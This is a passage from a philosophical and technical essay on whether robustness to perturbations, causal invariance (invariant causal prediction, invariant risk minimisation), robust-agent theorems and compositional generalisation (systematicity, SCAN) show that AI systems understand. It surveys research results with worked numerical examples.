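The robustness condition covers only changes that should not affect the answer. Freeborn separately requires that changes in the target produce systematic changes in the model. But he leaves aside what he calls causal understanding, which would also require correctly predicting the effects of interventions. A system that forecasts storms from a barometer might meet his four requirements as long as nobody touches the instrument. It would fail Woodward's if it also predicted a storm when someone pushed the needle down by hand.

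### Who chooses the perturbations

Applying the condition requires first choosing Π. Freeborn says that what counts as a structure-preserving change is "necessarily interest-relative". For an algebra problem, Π might include renaming the symbols. For an image classifier that names animals, it might include changes of background or lighting. If the classifier had to name the landscape instead, detecting grass would be correct, and Π would include swaps of animals.

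This can make the test look circular, because the tester has to decide what determines the right answer before testing whether a system tracks it. A tester who favours the system could also leave out any changes that the system would fail on. For example, the grass detector passes if Π contains only changes in the cow's pose and breed.

The best reply is that the tester's knowledge is separate from the system's. A teacher has to know the answers to an arithmetic exam but still learns something about the pupils from it. The test becomes circular only if the system's results determine what goes into Π. Freeborn requires bridge principles to be fixed at deployment and not "selected post hoc to rationalize success". He also says they must specify Π, so a tester should write Π down before seeing any results.

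Testers' interests also determine only the question, such as "which animal is this?", but whether a cow standing on sand is still a cow is a fact about cows. Testers can be wrong about such facts, and others can correct them. People exposed the false assumption behind the robustness proof for handwritten digits, described earlier, just by looking at the altered digits, without needing to know anything about the network.

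The reply is weaker where people disagree about the question. The X-ray network described earlier relied on the hospital's rate of pneumonia, which is evidence if doctors want the best guess about a patient but should make no difference if they want a reading of the lungs. The reply is also weaker when nobody yet knows what determines the answer, as with a disease of unknown cause, because we can't be confident that Π contains the right changes. A pass then shows stability under the changes that were tried, but it's unclear whether those were the ones that mattered.

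### Understanding as a sign of competence

A perturbation test records what a system does, while Freeborn's definition also concerns what is inside it. Some philosophers deny that this difference leaves a gap between passing the test and understanding. Robert Brandom identifies understanding with practical mastery, so a mathematics student should practise the moves until able to make them rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. If they are right, a broad enough perturbation test measures understanding, or at least everything valuable in it.

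Queloz and Beckmann disagree. They regard competence as behavioural, because it consists in succeeding at tasks, and understanding as cognitive, because it depends on how a mind is organised. They define understanding as having a mental model of a domain's structure that helps to predict and compress its data. Such a model is only one possible cause of competence that holds up across many situations. Kepler predicted the planets' motions well mainly because he understood the shape of their orbits, whereas Achilles fought well mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes.

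According to the Proxy Hypothesis, people have a concept of understanding because it gives them a quick way to find robust competence. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, but they rarely see enough of anyone's performance to judge. A passenger, for example, can't watch a pilot handle every possible emergency. It is easier to ask someone to explain a principle, work through a hard case or answer a what-if question. A few such questions can often show which of two students with identical exam marks memorised the answers.

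In 2023, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer took AI systems' "unpredictable errors and lack of robust generalization abilities" as key indicators that the systems lacked understanding. The hypothesis helps to explain this inference. If people use the concept of understanding to find robust competence, it makes sense for them to treat brittleness as evidence against understanding. This evidence can still mislead, since a system might understand a task and fail for some other reason. Each system also has to be judged separately, because later models may be less brittle than those of 2023.

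The practical case for using a proxy for robust competence is different for machines. A tester can try a language model on thousands of variations, far more than any passenger will see a pilot handle, and so can measure robust competence more directly. The usual questions may also be less revealing. Queloz and Beckmann say that these questions work because it is difficult, at least for humans, to keep explaining and predicting correctly without a mental model. This might be easier for a language model trained on many textbook explanations. But even thousands of variations cover only the changes that someone thought to include, so predictions about other conditions still depend on how the system produces its answers.

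### Compression without the right understanding

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin went further than Freeborn and declared that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann reply with the case of a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The stenographer and Kepler both shorten the records, but only Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next, because they exploit patterns in the motion of the planets rather than in the notation. A zip program is like the stenographer, since it finds repeated strings in a text without modelling what the text is about.

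In their view, compression always reflects some structure, but possibly the wrong one. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding because a good model makes data predictable, and predictable data need not be stored separately.

The same problem affects one of the signs they say people use to recognise understanding. They expect someone who understands to make mistakes in a pattern that reflects the limits of their model, and someone who doesn't to fail erratically. But the grass detector's mistakes are highly regular, since it fails whenever the cow leaves the grass. Regular mistakes suggest that a system has a model of something, but that could be the photograph collection instead of the animals.

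Queloz and Beckmann also argue that human understanding takes a simple form partly for social reasons. People have to demonstrate what they understand and teach it to others, which favours short principles. They describe learning as a search for the model M that minimises

L(D | M) + λL(M),

where λ is the weight given to simplicity. When predictive accuracy is the main pressure, they expect what they call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts well but is too complicated to explain. A neural network might therefore understand something without containing anything as tidy as Kepler's laws.

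### Evidence from inside the model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three tiers of understanding, each tied to a kind of internal organisation.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of one thing through a single internal feature. The cited example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature was fairly invariant, because it responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and selective, because it was most active only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model's answers identified it as the bridge, which shows that the feature influenced those answers.

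In the next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, a model links features in ways that match the facts, such as linking the bridge to San Francisco. Some models can also update this information as a situation changes. The top tier is principled understanding, in which one internal procedure covers many facts. For example, a method of addition covers sums that a model would otherwise have to store one by one.

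Beckmann and Queloz look for internal evidence because a language model usually runs many mechanisms at once, with memorised text and shortcuts operating alongside better mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, for example, one Claude model estimated the rough size of the sum with one mechanism, worked out the last digit with others, and combined the results. Even success across a broad range of tasks can't show which mechanisms produced the answers. A person who answered as well would probably deserve credit for understanding, but a language model can store far more shortcuts than a person can.

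Failures are also hard to interpret. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Researchers found that language models had a mechanism that processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which responded to what the sentences were about, could outweigh it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. Plausibility has no bearing on whether an argument is valid, so this would count as a failure on a perturbation test, even though the models had a mechanism that handled the logic correctly.

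## Why stable relationships should generalise

Freeborn's robustness condition requires a system's predictions to hold across a family of changes, but it doesn't explain which predictions will. The usual explanation is causal. Suppose a gardener wants to predict the height of tomato plants. One rule uses the water and light each plant has received, and another uses the length of its shadow at noon. The shadow rule is probably more accurate at first, because at any moment every shadow is the same multiple of the plant's height. But if the gardener measures the shadows at five o'clock, when the sun is lower, the rule overestimates every plant's height. The rule based on water and light still works, because the time of measurement has no effect on how plants grow.

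The general argument has three premises:

1. Each quantity in a system depends on its direct causes and some random variation.
2. A change in conditions can alter how some quantities arise without altering how the others do.
3. The change in question does not alter how the outcome arises from its causes.

The relationship between the outcome and its full set of direct causes is therefore the same before and after the change, so a rule that captured it will keep working. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, credit the second premise to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who called it "autonomy" in 1944, and to others. Woodward's account of explanation, described earlier, relies on the same idea.

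The conclusion no longer follows if the third premise is false, for instance if the gardener switches to a dwarf variety. The rule must also include all the causes. A rule based on water alone depends on plants getting the usual amount of light, so it will overestimate the growth of plants in the shade.

The argument does not show that a rule based on an effect, such as the shadow, or on a by-product, such as the height of nearby weeds, will hold in new conditions. The weeds grow with the same water, but only until someone pulls them up. Such a rule may still hold. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. Symptoms that depend on skin tone could mislead, but a symptom that doesn't would remain reliable, and adding it to the causes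 could improve predictions. The cow classifier also relies on an effect, since an animal has a cow's shape because it is a cow. Shape is still a good guide because a new background or camera does not change how cows develop.

This argument requires a relationship to stay the same, whereas the earlier definition, r(πx) = r(x), requires the representation to stay the same. The tomato plants can receive much more or less water than before, as long as their height depends on water in the same way. Dittrich and Kinne (2025) point out in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that tolerance to changes in the input does not guarantee a stable relationship with the answer.

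### Using stability to find causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reversed the argument by using stability to identify causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the candidate variables on data from several settings. A subset passes if a single rule that predicts the outcome from it has the same error distribution in every setting. The true set of direct causes should pass, but other subsets may pass too, so the method keeps only the variables that appear in every passing subset. Researchers can choose in advance the maximum risk of naming a false cause.

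One of their examples comes from experiments that switched off genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered cells than in the ordinary ones, so a rule with no predictors failed the test. Once the researchers accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The experiments had not altered either gene directly.

Users of the method don't need to know what differed between the settings, but the settings must differ, and nothing can have interfered with the outcome itself. If the settings are identical, even the empty subset can pass. No variable then appears in every passing subset, so the method identifies no causes, which is better than identifying the wrong ones.

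### A numerical example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the argument with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The noise terms are independent and average zero, and σ² differs between settings. Regression chooses the coefficients that give the smallest average squared error. When it predicts Y from X₁ alone, the coefficient is 1 in every setting. When it uses both variables, the rule is

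Ŷ = [1/(σ² + 1)] X₁ + [σ²/(σ² + 1)] X₂.

At σ² = 1 the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are both 0.5, but at σ² = 10 they are about 0.09 and 0.91. As σ² grows, X₁ predicts Y less accurately, while X₂ is still Y plus the same small amount of noise.

Using X₂ lowers the error that ordinary training minimises. At σ² = 10, the rule with both variables has an average squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for the rule with X₁ alone. Now suppose the noise in X₂ changes after training from variance 1 to variance v, perhaps because a less precise instrument has replaced the original. The error of the rule with X₁ alone stays at 10, while the error of the other rule, with its coefficients fixed at their training values, becomes (10 + 100v)/121.

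| Variance of the noise in X₂ | Error using X₁ alone | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 10 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 82.7 |

The rule with both variables is more accurate than the causal rule until the variance reaches 12, but after that its error grows without limit. The causal rule therefore protects against large changes, but it can be much less accurate when changes are small.

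The rule that uses both variables can also fail when the noise in X₂ stays the same. If σ² falls from 10 to 0.1, the error of the rule that uses X₁ alone falls to 0.1. The rule that uses both still gives X₂ a weight of 0.91, although most of the variation in X₂ is now noise, and its error is about 0.83.

Even the causal rule's error differs between settings, because it equals σ². Arjovsky and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction would therefore reject the right rule, since it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every setting. Methods that look for a representation with the same distribution in every setting would also fail, because X₁ varies more when σ² is larger.

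### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for cases like this one, and for inputs such as photographs, where nobody can list the candidate causes in advance. The training data come from several known settings, called environments. Let R_e(g ∘ r) be the average error in environment e of a network with representation r and readout g. The method chooses r and g to

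minimise Σ_e R_e(g ∘ r),

subject to the condition that, for every training environment e, no other readout g′ gives a lower R_e(g′ ∘ r).

In other words, once the representation is fixed, the same readout must be best in every environment. Suppose the training environments in the numerical example have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. If r keeps both variables, the best readout has coefficients 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other, so no readout meets the condition. If r keeps only X₁, the best coefficient is 1 in both. A constant representation also meets the condition, but the first part of the objective rules it out. Ordinary training on the pooled data would give coefficients of about 0.06 and 0.94.

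Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The best weight for a classifier to give grass then differs between the countries, which shows that the link between grass and cows is unstable.

Checking the condition exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment at each training step. The practical version fixes the readout as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty that grows when a small change to that multiplier would change the error in any environment. The supporting theorem, which *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises, covers linear representations and readouts. It guarantees that the rule will be invariant in all environments if the training environments are diverse enough.

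### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how much diversity the method needs. In their model, every input contains invariant features, whose relationship with the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relationship with the label varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure would come from the objective itself.

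In the linear case, the method finds the best invariant rule if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, its rule relies partly on environmental features. A rule that uses only environmental features can have a lower training error than the best invariant rule. The numerical example has one environmental feature, X₂, so two environments are enough. Photographs of cows also differ in weather, light, season, camera and much else, so pictures from five countries would probably be too few.

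The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some rules nearly satisfy the practical objective and give almost the same answers as the best invariant rule on the training data, but behave like a rule learned by ordinary training in any environment sufficiently unlike the training ones. If the environmental features' correlations with the label are reversed in that environment, such a rule's accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find one of these rules, but the objective barely penalises them unless the training environments come close to covering the ones where the system will later be used.

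### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, tested whether such methods help in practice in their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections. One was ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average error. No other method beat its average accuracy by more than one point. When the researchers tuned each method on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. On the wildlife-camera photographs described earlier, ordinary training scored 47.2% and invariant risk minimisation 47.9%.

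Colored MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading guide to the label. When the researchers tuned invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training for accuracy in the training environments, both scored about 52%. When they tuned on data from the test environment instead, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore produce a better rule, but the researchers could not identify the settings that would produce it from accuracy in the training environments.

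These comparisons don't show that invariance is useless. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that most of the image collections contain no explicit surface correlation that stops holding in the test data, so methods designed to ignore such correlations had little chance to help. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that these methods produced significant gains on medical data, but only when the researchers made the misleading correlation extreme. Even then, the methods did much worse than an ideal model that ignored the correlation.

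Ordinary training is still hard to beat. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), it scores 83.8% on a collection of photographs, cartoons, sketches and other art, compared with 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 86.4% for a newer method called SAGM. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains from specialised methods marginal, which fits their results on judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. The gain was larger in diagnosing motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. No method led on every task. Networks trained on the target conditions diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly, so even the best method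 left much room for improvement.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods often underperform. The training environments usually don't determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may be weak predictors where the system will operate. The numerical example has the second problem, since X₁ alone gives an error of 10, while both variables together give 0.91.

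A few labelled examples from the new conditions can help a learner choose between rules. Kostin and colleagues consider a learner that uses causal knowledge to list m possibly invariant rules and must then pick one using n new examples. For linear regression, they prove that the learner can benefit if the best rule's error is lower than the others' by at least roughly log(m)/n, given enough training data and limits on how far the inputs shift. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably pick the better rule.

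Unlabelled examples may help too. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) introduces a method that uses a few of them and reports a 38.9% improvement on Waterbirds over ordinary training, although most of the other methods it tested helped little. These approaches are less ambitious than invariant risk minimisation, which was supposed to work in unsampled conditions.

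### What a robust agent must have learned

The argument so far is that relying on causal relationships should make a model robust. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result in the other direction. An agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that chooses between options to achieve a goal, including a classifier that chooses labels. Good decisions are those with low regret, which is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one.

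A simplified example shows how someone could recover the model from the agent's choices. An agent bets on whether a lawn is wet and earns one point for a correct bet. Without interference, the lawn is wet 80% of the time. An examiner tells the agent that, with probability q, someone has covered the lawn and kept it dry. The chance that it is wet is then 0.8(1 − q), so the best bet switches from "wet" to "dry" at q = 0.375. An examiner who doesn't know the 80% figure can raise q until the agent switches, then calculate it as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The examiner then repeats the procedure with the sprinkler forced on and then forced off. If the two results differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

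An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.1 points, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, which would put the examiner's estimate between 73% and 89%. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may be impossible to detect from an imperfect agent's choices, but an optimal agent's choices reveal the exact model. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions under such shifts.

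The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, just as a bet doesn't make the lawn wet.
- At least one possible shift changes the best decision.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value without reference to the other variables, for example by forcing the sprinkler on.
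- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that manages without being told must have learned at least as much.

The result also has exceptions, such as a variable whose effects on the expected result cancel out exactly, but these require precise numerical coincidences.

The theorem requires robustness to far more shifts than any practical test includes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. The kind of shift also matters. The examiner learns about the lawn from the point at which the agent changes its bet. A cow classifier that correctly gives the same answer under every swap of background provides no such point, so the theorem does not imply that it has a causal model of cows.

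Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a causal model. Their result is weaker than what Freeborn requires. The theorem shows that the agent's choices, taken together, contain enough information for someone else to reconstruct the model, but not that the agent has a separate internal model or derives its decisions from one.

### Agents that pursue many goals

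*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents whose actions do affect their environment. The agent must achieve many goals in one environment, whereas the earlier theorem required it to cope with many altered environments. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In this theorem it means estimated probabilities for what happens next after each action in each state.

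The proof gives the agent goals it can achieve in either of two ways. For example, a robot might be in a building where a button sometimes opens a door. It can turn left, then press the button 50 times and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or it can turn right, then do the same and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A capable robot chooses the direction more likely to succeed. If it switches from right to left at about k = 40 as k increases, the button must open the door about 80% of the time.

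Let P be the true probability of some result and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Suppose that, on every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.11 at n = 51 and 0.011 at n = 5,001, so an accurate model is guaranteed only if the agent can handle very long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that care only about the next step need not contain any information about these probabilities.

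They also tried a version of the procedure on agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

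An agent that can pursue new goals may still be unprepared for a new environment. Suppose a running sprinkler and a wet lawn always appear together. The agent can plan without knowing which causes the other, because it would predict the same next state either way. It needs to know the direction of causation once someone disconnects the sprinkler. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

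### Variation in the training data

The theorems about agents describe what a robust system must have learned, but not whether it could have learned it from its training data. Richens and Everitt point out that robust prediction can involve a hidden problem of causal discovery. Even unlimited observations of two variables generally do not reveal which causes the other, so without further assumptions, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every shift in those variables.

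A learner can therefore acquire only the invariances that can be detected from the variation in its training data, unless its builders supply the missing knowledge. If σ² were 10 in both training environments of the numerical example, the rule that uses both variables would satisfy invariant risk minimisation and have the lower error. If cows stood on grass in 80% of the pictures from every country, comparing countries would give no reason to treat grass as an unreliable sign of a cow.

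Builders often train a network to ignore irrelevant changes by altering the training examples. In most of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparisons, every method, including ordinary training, learned from randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured photographs. Such alterations make a network less sensitive to those changes, which may partly explain why ordinary training did well. This approach works only for changes that someone has thought of and can imitate.

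Dittrich and Kinne describe the benefit of variation in terms of compression. The rule "grass means cow" is short, but every new environment where it fails adds exceptions the system must store. They predict a crossover point beyond which the stable rule takes less storage than the short rule and its exceptions. They expect the stable rule to match the real causes only if the environments vary in enough ways and their mechanisms can change separately.

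Variation may also help with correlations that were not in the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports an experiment on two models that answer questions about images. As their extra training included more kinds of misleading correlation, both became more accurate on kinds they had not seen. But they also became less accurate on ordinary images, possibly because they had been relying on shortcuts that usually work there.

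## Recombining familiar parts in new ways

Varied training data helps a learner, but no dataset can include every combination of object properties. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes make 1,000 possible objects, and every further property with ten values multiplies that number by ten. A learner that represents colour, shape and size separately needs only 30 parts to represent all 1,000 objects, whereas one that stores each object whole has to see every one.

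Handling a new combination is a different task from tolerating noise. If a network has been trained on red squares, a blurred red square looks much like its training images, and the correct answer is the same. If it has also been trained on circles, but never red ones, a sharp picture of a red circle may contain no unfamiliar color or shape. But the correct answer, "red circle", is new, so a network that only ignored small changes would not produce it.

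A factor is a property such as colour or shape. A recombination test uses combinations of factor values that do not appear in the training data, but each individual value must appear there in some other combination.

Suppose the training set T contains only red squares and blue circles, and the test uses red circles. Colour and shape always go together in T, so a network asked to name the colour could rely on shape and still get every training example right. A wrong answer about the red circle might reflect this ambiguity in the data instead of an inability to recombine. Adding blue squares to T removes the ambiguity while keeping the red circle new.

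### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people recombine ideas. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. The argument has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
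2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. Both thoughts contain the same representations of John, Mary and loving in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Connectionist networks lack such parts. A network could therefore be capable of one thought and not the other.

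Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism is not an adequate theory of the mind. They allowed that a network could be built to run a "classical" system, which manipulates symbols as a computer program does, but then connectionism would describe only the hardware. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, point out that they did not say how to tell whether a network runs such a system.

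Critics disputed several premises. Daniel Dennett doubted that the first holds for all thinkers, since some animals seem able to think that a lion wants to eat them but not that they want to eat the lion. Even if he is right, the systematicity of human thought still needs explaining. Kenneth Aizawa challenged the third premise by arguing that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A program could have symbols for John, Mary and loving, plus a rule that allows them in only one order.

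The most influential connectionist reply, from Paul Smolensky, was aimed at the fourth premise. Suppose a network represents John as (1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1). If it simply adds the parts of a thought, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both come out as (1, 1). Smolensky's method first multiplies each person by a list of numbers for the role that person plays:

thought = Σ role ⊗ filler,

where ⊗ means that every number in the first list multiplies every number in the second. If the lover's role is (1, 0) and the loved one's is (0, 1), "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). In this simple case the first two numbers identify the lover and the last two the person loved. With other lists the parts may be spread over all the numbers, but a fixed calculation can still recover who plays each role, as long as no role's list is a weighted sum of the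 others.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such parts are not really present. They argued that an observer can calculate that John is in the thought, but only the whole pattern of activity can cause anything. Parts may therefore be recoverable from a representation without the network using them, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Binding parts to roles

Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, argue that to recombine familiar parts, a brain or network must use the same neurons to represent the lion in "the lion is larger than the monkey" and in "the lion preys on the monkey". Its neurons for "larger than" must also be the same whether it is comparing animals or sums of money. Otherwise it would miss what these thoughts have in common.

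The links between parts must also be temporary. One proposal from the 1980s is that neurons representing linked parts fire at the same time. To represent a lion larger than a monkey, the neurons for "lion" fire in step with those for "larger", and the neurons for "monkey" fire in step with those for "smaller". To represent a monkey larger than a lion, the same neurons fire with the timing swapped. Smolensky's method doesn't use timing, and in the example above John corresponds to a different number in each role. Hummel and Heaton argue that fixed units for particular pairings of role and filler are useful for long-term memory but can't make a symbol system on their own.

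Some recombination is simple. A cat in an unfamiliar house can tell which surfaces it can walk on, which requires attaching only one property to one new object. Judging whether one object will fit inside another involves two roles, and either object could fill either role. Hummel and Heaton ran 17 simulations of systems with and without the ability to combine several role bindings into one structure and to match such structures with each other. The results fit their view that symbolic thought needs both abilities as well as temporary binding. Such simulations show what the mechanisms can do, but a trained network might achieve the same behaviour in another way.

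### SCAN and what followed

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the debate into a test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 simple commands with sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the usual design for translation at the time. They divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

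| Training data | Test data | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks had learned "jump" and, from commands such as "walk twice", had learned "twice", but they almost never managed to combine the two. "Turn left" was easier because its action also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which means turning left and then walking. Testing on the random split didn't reveal the problem, just as testing an image classifier on new photographs from the same old collection doesn't reveal that it is detecting grass.

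In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could learn to recombine familiar parts if it was trained to do so. They used meta-learning, or learning how to learn a type of task. For each of 100,000 small invented languages, the network was given a few example phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases. Twenty-five people took a similar test with made-up words such as "dax", which stood for a red circle. The people were right 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%, and both made some of the same kinds of mistake. With a version of this training for SCAN, the network was at least 99.78% accurate on three splits that required familiar words in new combinations, but it got every answer wrong on the split with longer sequences.

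*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) disputes that this amounts to human-like systematicity, and argues that such networks succeed, if at all, only within a very narrow meta-learning setup. The failure on longer sequences supports that criticism. Lake and Baroni did show that an ordinary network can behave systematically without built-in symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why thought is systematic, and this network behaves systematically partly because the experimenters chose training tasks that rewarded it. A defender could reply that children get similar practice whenever they have to use a new word in a sentence.

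SCAN is now mainly of historical interest. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on the longer sequences from 16% to 99.7% by changing the prompt. They had the model split each command into shorter ones and build up the answer, rather than reason through the whole command. SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training, but that can't explain the difference between two prompts given to the same model.

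### A geometry for recombination

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study image networks in which a linear readout identifies each property. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these networks can recombine familiar properties successfully only if their representations are linear and orthogonal.

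The first is that the representation is a sum with one term for each property:

r(x) = u_colour + u_shape + …

The second condition is that changing different properties moves the representation in directions at right angles to each other. The following example shows why this matters. In both columns, red adds (1, 0) to the representation. Being a circle adds (0, 1) in the left column, which is at right angles to red, and (−1, 1) in the right column, which is not.

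| Picture | Right angles | Not at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square (training) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square (training) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue circle (training) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Red circle (test) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

On data like this, standard training moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In both columns, that boundary gives the rule "red if the first number is above 0.5", which labels the red circle correctly in the left column but labels it blue in the right. The rule "red if the two numbers add up to more than 0.5" works better in the right column and also fits all three training pictures, but training doesn't favour it. As in the Waterbirds experiment described earlier, the representation contains the information, but the readout doesn't use it.

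The proof covers properties with two values each. It assumes that the representation stays fixed while the readout is retrained, and that retraining on any permitted set of combinations gives exactly the same probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call the last assumption an idealisation, so a network that falls somewhat short of the two conditions could still recombine well in practice.

Existing image networks fall short of representing properties as fully separate, additive terms. Uselis and colleagues examined the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match pictures with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from pictures alone. Sums of separate terms explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different properties had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means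 right angles, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

The researchers then trained readouts on 10% of the possible combinations and tested them on others. On all three image collections, the readouts predicted the properties of unseen combinations more accurately for networks whose representations were closer to a sum. This is a correlation across networks, so better training might have improved both the geometry and the accuracy.

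A plain sum also doesn't record which property belongs to which object. A red circle beside a blue square contains the same colours and shapes as a blue circle beside a red square, which is the same problem as in "John loves Mary". Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover such bindings or spatial relations. They give the example of a picture of a person on a cat, which is much rarer than one of a cat on a person. The geometry they describe would help a network detect the person, but not determine who is on top.

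### Whether the network uses the parts

Lovering and Pavlick turned Fodor's later criteria for concepts into four tests. They made pictures in 18 classes, each with a nonsense name and defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal row of smooth ovals. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on large collections of pictures.

The first test measured whether the concepts were grounded, meaning that the right visible features determined the label. Accuracy was about 98% on pictures that differed only in the defining features. When the researchers gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, then tested on pictures where colour did not indicate the class, the pretrained networks' accuracy fell to about 75%, compared with 5.6% for chance.

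In the second test, the researchers checked whether a concept was reusable. They trained probes to recognise layouts using only smooth ovals, then tried them on other shapes and edges. These probes were right about 75% of the time, well above chance, and did better after training on more varied classes. The networks therefore represented "horizontal" in much the same way whatever the shape.

To test whether concepts were modular, the researchers removed information about one property from the representation. Probes could then no longer detect that property, but could mostly still detect the other two. In the harder setting, where the probes had less varied training, the removal sometimes also damaged the other properties.

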